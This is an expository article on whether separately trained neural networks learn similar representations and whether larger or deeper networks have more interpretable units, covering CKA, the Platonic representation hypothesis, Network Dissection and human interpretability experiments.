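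The second term penalizes the size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units to predict from. One-to-one matching is the extreme case, in which each unit has a single nonzero weight.

In conv1 and conv2, a fairly strong penalty hardly harmed the predictions. Raising λ from 0 to 0.001 increased the error from 0.170 to 0.172 in conv1 and from 0.372 to 0.392 in conv2. With suitable penalties, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a conv1 unit and 2.5 to predict a conv2 unit. In conv3 to conv5, the error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty, close to the 0.5 or so that remained in every layer under the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues did not know whether the later layers really differed or the training of the mapping had failed.

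They also grouped units that were similar across networks. In conv2, four units in one network and three in another formed a group that responds to green objects. The two sets of units respond to the same range of inputs, but each network divides that range among its units differently.

The networks share a subspace but not a basis. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few directions, and a basis is the particular set of directions that the units represent. On a flat map, east and north are one basis and north-east and north-west are another, and either pair can describe every point. Li and colleagues describe the first two layers as a mix, in which some units are important enough to recur individually across networks and others recur only as small groups.

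### Comparing whole layers

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) applied a stricter test to networks that again differed only in their starting weights, and found less similarity. It looked for a set of units in each of two networks where each unit in either set is nearly a weighted sum of units in the other. In most convolutional layers these matching sets were very small, and in deep networks there were almost none.

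Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, attributed much of this apparent difference to the choice of measure. They compared images instead of units, using a table with a row and a column for each image. Each cell records how similar a layer's activations are for two images. Tables made from the same images can be compared across networks, even if the layers have different numbers of units.

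Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let *Y* hold the other's. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖ with subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. It is also equal to the sum of products of matching cells in the two image tables. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two layers place the images in the same arrangement, apart from overall scale, and a low score means that images close together in one layer tend not to be close in the other.

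To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression found it 45.4% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that gives every direction in a layer equal importance, found it at most 10.6% of the time.

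CKA succeeds largely because it gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. This also limits what a high score can show. Suppose that nine tenths of the variance in each of two layers lies along a direction they share, and the remaining tenth lies along unrelated directions, one in each layer. Their CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. In Kornblith's networks, the last layer before the classifier had 64 units, but two networks shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

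### Whether larger networks are more alike

Widening networks seemed to make their representations more similar. As Kornblith and colleagues added channels, the CKA between separately trained copies rose towards 1, and early layers reached high similarity with fewer channels than later ones. Early layers, but not later ones, were also similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the team compared networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers appeared to fit between the shallower network's layers.

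Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, extended the comparison to much larger networks and found a limit to this convergence. They trained ResNets with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the usual width on CIFAR-10. They used ten random seeds for each size, which fix the starting weights and other random choices in training. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers, mostly later ones, had almost the same representation, a pattern the researchers call the block structure.

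Layers outside the block were fairly similar across seeds and architectures. Across architectures, the most similar layers were at about the same relative depth. Layers inside the block differed greatly between training runs. A small ResNet, with 38 layers and the usual width, had no block, and its layers were almost as similar across seeds as they were within one network.

The block seems to depend on the network's size relative to the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same networks on fewer images, the block appeared in narrower ones too. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations were barely more accurate at the end of the block than at the start, and deleting some of the block's layers reduced the network's accuracy only slightly.

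A single direction accounts for most of the variance within the block, and each layer passes it on to the next. CKA therefore mainly measures whether two networks share that direction. The low scores between runs show that the dominant direction differs, but not how much the remaining directions or the individual units agree.

Wide and deep networks also made different mistakes. On ImageNet, networks with similar overall accuracy had small but statistically significant differences in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes. The wide networks were more accurate on structures and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones were more accurate on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

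Size had opposite effects in the two studies. Kornblith's plain ten-layer networks became more alike as they widened, while part of the large ResNets became specific to each training run. The networks differed in depth, design and size relative to the data, so neither result establishes a general effect of size.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest version of the claim that networks become more alike as they grow. They argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see the world only through data such as photographs and sentences.

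They give three reasons for expecting convergence:

- A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable solutions to choose from than one that has to do only a few.
- A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one, so two large networks are more likely to find the same one than two small ones.
- Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think that this preference grows with size.

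To test the claim within vision, they compared 78 image models with varied architectures, training objectives and datasets. Their measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each image, it finds the *k* most similar images according to each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the two lists for image *i*. If *k* is 10 and the lists share four images, that image scores 0.4. Huh and colleagues sorted the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The strong models agreed closely with each other, much more than the weak ones did.

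Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest agreement score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that researchers' shared habits and hardware may push models towards similar designs, which would make the models alike for reasons other than the reality they represent.

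The hypothesis has a mathematical core. Consider a model that sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from a random draw. Under idealised conditions, the best such model assigns each observation *x* a list of activations *f*(*x*) so that

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

The left side multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to measure their similarity. The right side is the logarithm of how much more often the observations occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. If photographs and sentences recorded the same events one to one, those frequencies would be the same for both, and the two models would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues note that real data does not meet this condition. A sentence about an eclipse omits much of what a photograph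 shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Retests of the hypothesis

Several teams re-examined this evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. With a fixed set of images, wider layers have more features that can covary by chance, and the CKA of unrelated layers grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of images. Depth adds a further bias because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score for the deeper models tends to be higher by chance alone.

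Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the images of one model so that they no longer corresponded to the other's. They recomputed the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, took a high percentile τ of the resulting scores as the level that chance can reach, and rescaled the observed score *s*:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibrating for chance reduces a CKA of 0.40 to 0.14 when the chance level is 0.30. After this calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement of the data.

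The same bias may have contributed to the rise in CKA with width that Kornblith and colleagues found, because their convolutional layers could have more activations than there were test images. Nguyen and colleagues used an estimator that removes this kind of bias, so the bias should not affect the block structure.

The other retests disagree about what survives:

- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10. They conclude that the two share broad categories and differ in how they arrange items within them.
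- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items into a single network of shortest connections for each model and compared the links. Agreement on which items are linked grew with model ability, but it weakened when they also required the distances to match.
- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the teams partly disagree because they apply tests of different strictness. They found that about 88% of the links shared in You's comparison simply join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test largely repeats the neighbour test. They also found that Gröger's correction can itself remove a trend when it applies to the best pair of layers. With a fixed layer, CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

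These disputes mostly concern agreement between images and text. Agreement among image models is stronger. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool, pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, while the overlap for image–text pairs collapsed. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between two image models' tables of distances was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, so that pair is a weak test of convergence between unlike models.

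Similar architectures can also produce similar representations without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made these models less similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained convolutional networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. This shows that training changes the representation, but not how much of the similarity between two trained networks comes from their shared architecture.

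### Why similar layers can have different units

Even a perfect score for two layers would not mean that their units detect the same things. Suppose network A has one unit that responds to cats, with activation *a*₁, and another that responds to cars, with activation *a*₂. The two vary equally and independently. Network B has the units

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_2-a_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

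B's units are A's units rotated by 45 degrees. The example ignores rectifiers, which would remove negative values. The distance between any two images is the same in both networks, so their CKA is exactly 1 and their nearest neighbours are identical. However, *b*₁ responds to both cats and cars. A person looking at the photographs that activate it most would call it polysemantic, while each of A's units would seem to detect one kind of object. Every unit in B has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in A, so unit matching would find no exact counterpart for any of them.

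The similarity formula behind the Platonic hypothesis, ⟨*f*(*x*ₐ), *f*(*x*ᵦ)⟩, also gives the same values when all of a model's activations are rotated. Even if the hypothesis were entirely right, two converged models could therefore have completely different units.

Experiments on real models show similarity of this kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examined, for each word or image class, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word or predict that class. One model's directions had to be rotated to match another's, but a single rotation approximately aligned them, including those for words and classes not used to fit it.

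Another test joins the first half of one network to the second half of another and trains only a linear layer between them. If the combined network works, the second half can use the first half's features after some remixing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which this worked for a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places, and in which early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), convolutional networks that differ only in their starting weights can keep close to their original accuracy when joined this way. Because the linear layer can mix units freely, success doesn't show that any unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

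*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, since both might track something that is only correlated with it.

The choice of units is not arbitrary, however. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduced a version of unit matching that can divide one unit's match among several partners, so it can compare layers of different sizes. It gradually rotated the activations of one convolutional network and measured how well its units still matched those of another. If each network's units pointed in random directions within a shared space, the rotation should make no difference on average. The results instead suggested that the networks' units point in similar, though not identical, directions. This held for networks with different starting weights, for a 20-layer ResNet compared with a 16-layer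 VGG, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One likely reason is the rectifier, which acts on each unit separately and so distinguishes the units' directions from others in the layer.

Larger comparisons are consistent with this view. A review in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a 2025 study of vision networks in which early layers best matched early layers and late layers best matched late ones, even when units could only be paired one-to-one. The unit scores were well above chance, but a layer could score that high even if only a minority of its units matched closely and many had no counterpart, as in the middle layers of Li's four networks.

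## The view that deeper networks are more interpretable

If the directions of a network's units are not arbitrary, researchers can ask how many units respond to something people have a word for, and whether some networks have more of them than others. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to count these units. The method compares each unit with a large set of labelled visual concepts and records which concept, if any, the unit picks out. When they applied it to four architectures in 2017, the one with the most layers scored highest and the one with the fewest scored lowest. In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues added a fifth architecture, DenseNet, and drew the same conclusion.

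Both papers use "interpretable" narrowly, to mean how closely single units match concepts that people have labelled. The score comes from labelled images alone, so nobody has to inspect the units.

### The Broden dataset

The concepts come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of annotated photographs. It contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

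To combine the five collections, the team merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only labels with at least ten images.

| Category | Labels | Average samples per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
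| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The categories add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one. Their unequal sizes affect any count of distinct concepts. A layer that detected every colour, texture and material in Broden would score only 90, while one that detected objects could score up to 584.

### How the method scores a unit

For each unit *k*, Network Dissection proceeds as follows:

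1. It runs every Broden image *x* through the network and records the unit's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold *T*ₖ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, *M*ₖ(*x*).
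5. It compares the mask with *L*꜀(*x*), the pixels labelled with concept *c*, and repeats this for every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include all the images that have a label in the same category as *c*. Suppose a unit's mask covers 600 pixels in these images, dogs cover 1,000, and 160 pixels belong to both. The union is 600 + 1,000 − 160 = 1,440 pixels, and the score is 160/1,440, or 0.11. If grass covers 5,000 pixels and overlaps the mask in 80 of them, the unit's score for grass is 80/5,520, or 0.014.

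A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, so this one detects dogs and not grass. That cut-off is fairly low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. It is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks.

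The 0.5% threshold limits what kind of concept a unit can match. If a colour covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit whose whole mask fell on that colour would score only 0.5/10, or 0.05, and no unit could detect a colour that covered more than an eighth of the pixels. A tight threshold therefore favours specific concepts over broad ones. When Zhou and colleagues tried looser thresholds, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both matched "brown" best. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, the method missed some objects.

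A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the distinct concepts that at least one unit detects. MIT's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a page on the project's website, lists the results for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. Six of the units detect trees, five grass, three roads, two cars and two mountains, so these 18 units add only five to the score.

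If a unit scores above the threshold for several concepts, the method keeps only the highest-scoring one. A polysemantic unit that responded to both cat faces and car fronts would therefore count as one detector, just like a unit that responded only to cats. GoogLeNet's unit 225 in module 4e, for example, detects dogs with a score of 0.152 but also responds to horses. A high number of unique detectors means that a layer's units cover many concepts between them, not that each unit responds to only one.

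### Comparing the labels with human judgements

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. In earlier work, people had looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and written a short phrase describing what the patches had in common. Other raters then judged whether each phrase was valid, which left 882 interpretable units across the five convolutional layers. For the new test, raters saw fifteen images with the relevant patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which.

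| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels improved towards the end of the network, but raters still rejected nearly three in ten at conv5. The extended paper's breakdown by category shows that the texture labels were the weakest there. Raters accepted 39% of the method's texture labels, compared with 96% of the human ones. For objects the figures were 75% and 90%. For scenes, raters accepted slightly more of the method's labels than of the human ones, 86% against 81%.

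Some of the disagreements are about how to describe a pattern. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", another "chequered" where they wrote "windows", and a third "sky" where they wrote "blue". In such cases the method has found the right pixels, but its label may name a more complex concept than the unit detects.

The test has two limits that affect the comparison of architectures. It covered only units that people had already interpreted, so it does not show how often the method labels units that people find meaningless. It also covered only AlexNet, so it would not reveal whether the labels fit the units of a larger network less well. If they did, the score would overstate how interpretable that network is.

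### Rotating a layer

A count of interpretable units is informative only if units differ in interpretability from other directions in the layer. Bau and colleagues quote an earlier finding that there is "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of units. If that were so, the layer as a whole would represent the concepts, and any direction would be about as interpretable as any other. Alternatively, training may align concepts with individual units.

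To decide between them, the team applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This is the same operation as the 45-degree rotation of the cat and car units, but in 256 dimensions. If *f*(*x*) is the list of activations at one position and *Q* is the rotation, the new list is *r* = *Qf*(*x*), and each of its entries mixes all the original units.

The rotation destroys no information. If *g* stands for the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into a prediction, a modified version can undo the rotation before it continues:

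$$g'(r)=g(Q^{\mathsf T}r)=g(Q^{\mathsf T}Qf(x))=g(f(x))$$

The modified network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but its rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The team also tried rotations of a fifth of the full amount, two fifths and so on, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

The modified network may still rely on the original units, since it has to recover them first, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from the rotated activations directly. They froze an AlexNet's convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the fully connected layers above them. The network classified 50.3% of the scenes correctly before retraining. Afterward it reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and one trained on ImageNet,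 and the number of unique detectors dropped sharply in both.

These results are strong evidence against the view that all directions are equally interpretable. They also show that accuracy and interpretability are separate properties, because two networks that make identical predictions can have very different numbers of unique detectors. However, the comparison is with random directions, most of which mix many unrelated units, so some carefully chosen combination of units might still match a concept better than any single unit does.

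The test also showed a weakness of judging units by their top images, the ones that activate them most. For most concepts, the best single unit scored higher than the best rotated direction and had more consistent top images. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well than the best single unit over the whole dataset.

### The ranking of architectures

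Bau and colleagues then compared networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, Places205 and Places365. They used only the last convolutional layer of each network, "for simplicity", because most detectors for objects and other complex concepts form there. With DenseNet included, Zhou and colleagues give this order:

ResNet-152 > DenseNet-161 > VGG-16 > GoogLeNet > AlexNet

The 2017 paper concludes that "deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability." The extended paper uses "seem to have" instead of "appear to allow", and adds that the structure of individual layers differs across architectures. But in a later passage on layer width, it drops this caution and states that "interpretability increases with depth", citing its comparison of architectures as evidence.

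The published counts for the two ends of the ranking cover only object detectors. They come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba on the same project.

| Network | Training data | Units in the last convolutional layer | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
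| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |

ResNet-152 detects about twice as many distinct objects as AlexNet after training on Places and more than three times as many after training on ImageNet. But ResNet's layer is eight times as wide, which gives it many more chances to match a concept. The training data can matter as much as the architecture, since AlexNet's count nearly doubles when it is trained on Places instead of ImageNet. Extra training time made little difference to the score. MIT's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors of the AlexNet described above after half as much training, when they covered three more concepts.

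The extra units mostly repeat concepts. On Places, AlexNet has about two object-detecting units for each object it covers, and ResNet-152 has about nine. The object with the most detectors also depends on the network and its data. In both ImageNet networks that object is dogs, whereas on Places it is water in AlexNet and airplanes in ResNet. Objects with more detectors do not have more accurate ones, at least in ResNet-152, where the number of units for an object had almost no correlation with their average score (*r* = 0.08).

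The ranking follows depth only loosely. VGG-16 scores higher than GoogLeNet, although it has 16 layers and GoogLeNet has 22. ResNet-152 scores higher than DenseNet-161, which has more layers. The order also depends on the training data. In the 2017 chart of fourteen networks, VGG-16 leads GoogLeNet only among networks trained on scenes, while GoogLeNet leads among those trained on ImageNet.

Besides counting concepts, one can measure how closely a network's best unit matches a given concept. For five objects, Bau and colleagues list the highest scores among the convolutional units of three networks trained on Places365.

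| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

ResNet-152 has the best-matching unit for four of the five objects chosen for display. GoogLeNet beats VGG-16 on four, although VGG-16 detects more concepts. GoogLeNet's best units for houses, dogs, plants and airplanes are in module 4e, several layers before the end of the network. Counting only units in the last convolutional layer leaves these out, which may put GoogLeNet at a disadvantage. Five objects are too few to rank the architectures, but they show that the order could change with the layer and the measure.

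Zhou and colleagues list several possible biases of their method. It misses concepts that Broden lacks, including ones that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. A unit that detects something narrower than a Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may score too low on "chair" to count. The method also misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly, and an enlarged activation map can be a few pixels out of place. These problems could affect any network. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that counting unique detectors "might favor large networks", which bears directly on the ranking.

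### Interpretable units and accuracy on new tasks

Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more useful for other tasks. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise forty human actions, such as gardening. Accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors. In the extended paper, they repeated the test with two sets of scene photographs and one of objects, and again found a positive correlation.

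However, the networks formed two separate clusters. Those trained on human labels had more object detectors and higher accuracy than the self-supervised ones, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two kinds of training. Even within the labelled group, more detectors did not always mean higher accuracy. The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet was the most accurate network on actions, although the one trained on Places365 had more unique object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network also needs detectors that suit the new task.

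### Later layers detect more complex things

The finding about layer position is separate from the ranking and better supported. In each network Zhou and colleagues examined, detectors for objects and scenes became more common in later layers. The change is easiest to see in AlexNet, for which the extended paper breaks down the interpretable units from the human test by type.

| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
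|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 and 35 of the 194 in conv5. The share of units that people could interpret rose from 59% in conv1 to 76% in conv5, although it dipped to 49% in conv2. This evidence does not depend on Broden's vocabulary, since people wrote their own descriptions.

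The number of object units in the middle layers can be misleading, because Broden's objects include things that a network can recognise by texture or colour alone. MIT's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a page on an AlexNet's third layer, lists nine units that detect grass and seven that detect trees. The fifth layer of the same network, after longer training, has about as many detectors (99) but covers 61 concepts. Later layers therefore seem to increase the variety of concepts more than the number of detectors.

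Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to composition. Each layer builds its features from those of the layer before, so a unit can combine simpler patterns into a more complex one. InceptionV1's car unit, for example, combines windows and wheels. A unit in the first layer can't represent a car because its only input is a small patch of pixels.

This explains differences between the layers of one network well. To explain differences between networks, it must also assume that adding layers keeps producing more complex concepts that people can name. A few layers are enough to detect many objects, since AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer already detects 40 kinds of object after training on Places. If composition were the whole explanation, the deeper GoogLeNet should also score higher than VGG-16, but on scenes it does not.

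Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, traced the trend through all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Their counts are not comparable with those from 2017 because they changed the method. They replaced Broden's annotations with a trained segmentation model, which labels each pixel of a photograph, expanded the list of concepts to 1,825, and set each unit's mask to cover its top 1% of activations instead of 0.5%. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of object part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part. The number of parts matched peaked shortly before the number of whole objects, as one would expect if the network builds objects from parts.

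The team found a different pattern in a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. Of its 15 convolutional layers, the fifth had units that matched the most kinds of objects and parts. A generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier, starting with a compact code and ending with pixels. Its last layers have to produce colours and edges, so distance from the input does not by itself make a layer's concepts more complex.

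### Removing units from a network

A unit can match a concept without the network making any use of it. The 2020 study tested this by setting units' outputs to zero in the VGG-16 scene classifier, without retraining it. The researchers then measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, in a test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The four units whose removal most impaired the network's recognition of ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team ranked all 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired recognition on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images.

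| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of that ability but almost none of its ability to recognise other scenes. The pattern held across all 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

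The researchers chose these units by importance, not by how well they matched a concept, so the experiment alone does not show that interpretable units matter more. When they compared the two measures, they found that units among the four most important for many scenes matched concepts more closely than units important for one scene or none. A detector for trees or snow helps a network recognise many kinds of place, which may be why such detectors form without labels for trees or snow.

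Unit 150 responds to airplanes, although the training labels include places where airplanes are common, such as runways and hangars, but not airplanes themselves. The detector also generalises to ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on. A simple threshold on the unit's strongest activation separated airplanes from other objects in these photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

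The team removed 20 units associated with trees from the generator, a network that produces pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

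## The view that depth and scale do not make units easier to understand

Network Dissection scores units without human judges. A more direct test is to show people what a unit responds to and ask them to predict its response to new images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. People understood the units of all nine about equally well, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest.

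The researchers had started from the opposite hypothesis, that the growth of networks and training datasets might also have made single units easier to understand. They had two reasons. First, earlier work had shown that models trained on larger datasets make more human-like decisions, in that they tend to get the same images wrong as people do. Such models may rely on the features that people use rather than on accidental patterns in the data, and people should find those features easier to recognise. Second, a larger network has more units, so it has less need for superposition, in which several features are spread over the same units. Each unit might then respond to fewer unrelated things.

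Scale here means the number of parameters (the weights and biases learned in training) and the number of training images. Adding layers is only one way to make a network larger, so some of the comparisons are better evidence about depth than others.

### The two-choice task

Borowski and colleagues devised the task for InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to other networks. A participant sees two sets of nine reference images. Those on the right of the screen activate a unit strongly, and those on the left activate it as weakly as possible. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the one that better matches the images on the right and rates their confidence on a three-point scale. The instructions ask only about matching images, so participants don't need to know anything about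 neural networks. They learn the task from practice trials and find out after every answer whether they were right.

The reference images are either natural exemplars or feature visualizations, while the query images are always photographs. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. A model's score is the average over its units.

For each unit, the researchers ranked ImageNet's training images by how strongly they activated it. They set aside the top 180 as possible reference images and the next 20 as query images, enough for 20 trials. They split the 180 into nine groups of 20 by rank and gave each trial one image from each group, so that no trial had more extreme references than another. They chose the weakly activating images the same way from the other end of the ranking. The experiment used ten of these trials and collected three answers to each, giving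 30 answers per unit from 30 different people.

The strongly activating query image ranked between 181st and 200th among about 1.2 million photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues chose such extreme images to make the task as easy as possible, so the main scores measure only how well people recognise a unit's most extreme responses.

### Nine models and 767 units

The nine models differ in several respects, and some appear in more than one comparison.

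| What varies | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From InceptionV1 (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Depth and width | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each against a CLIP version |
| Robustness | ResNet-50, Robust ResNet-50 |

WideResNet-50 has as many layers as ResNet-50 but more units in them. ViT-B is a vision transformer. The CLIP versions learned to match pictures with their captions, using 400 million examples from the LAION collection. The ordinary versions trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Robust ResNet-50 was also trained to resist adversarial examples.

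The largest difference in depth is between InceptionV1, which has 22 layers, and DenseNet-201, which has 201. These networks also connect their layers differently, so comparing them is more like the comparison in Network Dissection than a controlled test of depth.

The researchers drew 84 units from each model. They picked a layer at random and then a unit at random within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers. In a network with one layer of 64 units and another of 2,048, drawing directly from all the units would select the wider layer 97% of the time, while picking the layer first selects each one half the time. Network Dissection's ranking used only the last convolutional layer.

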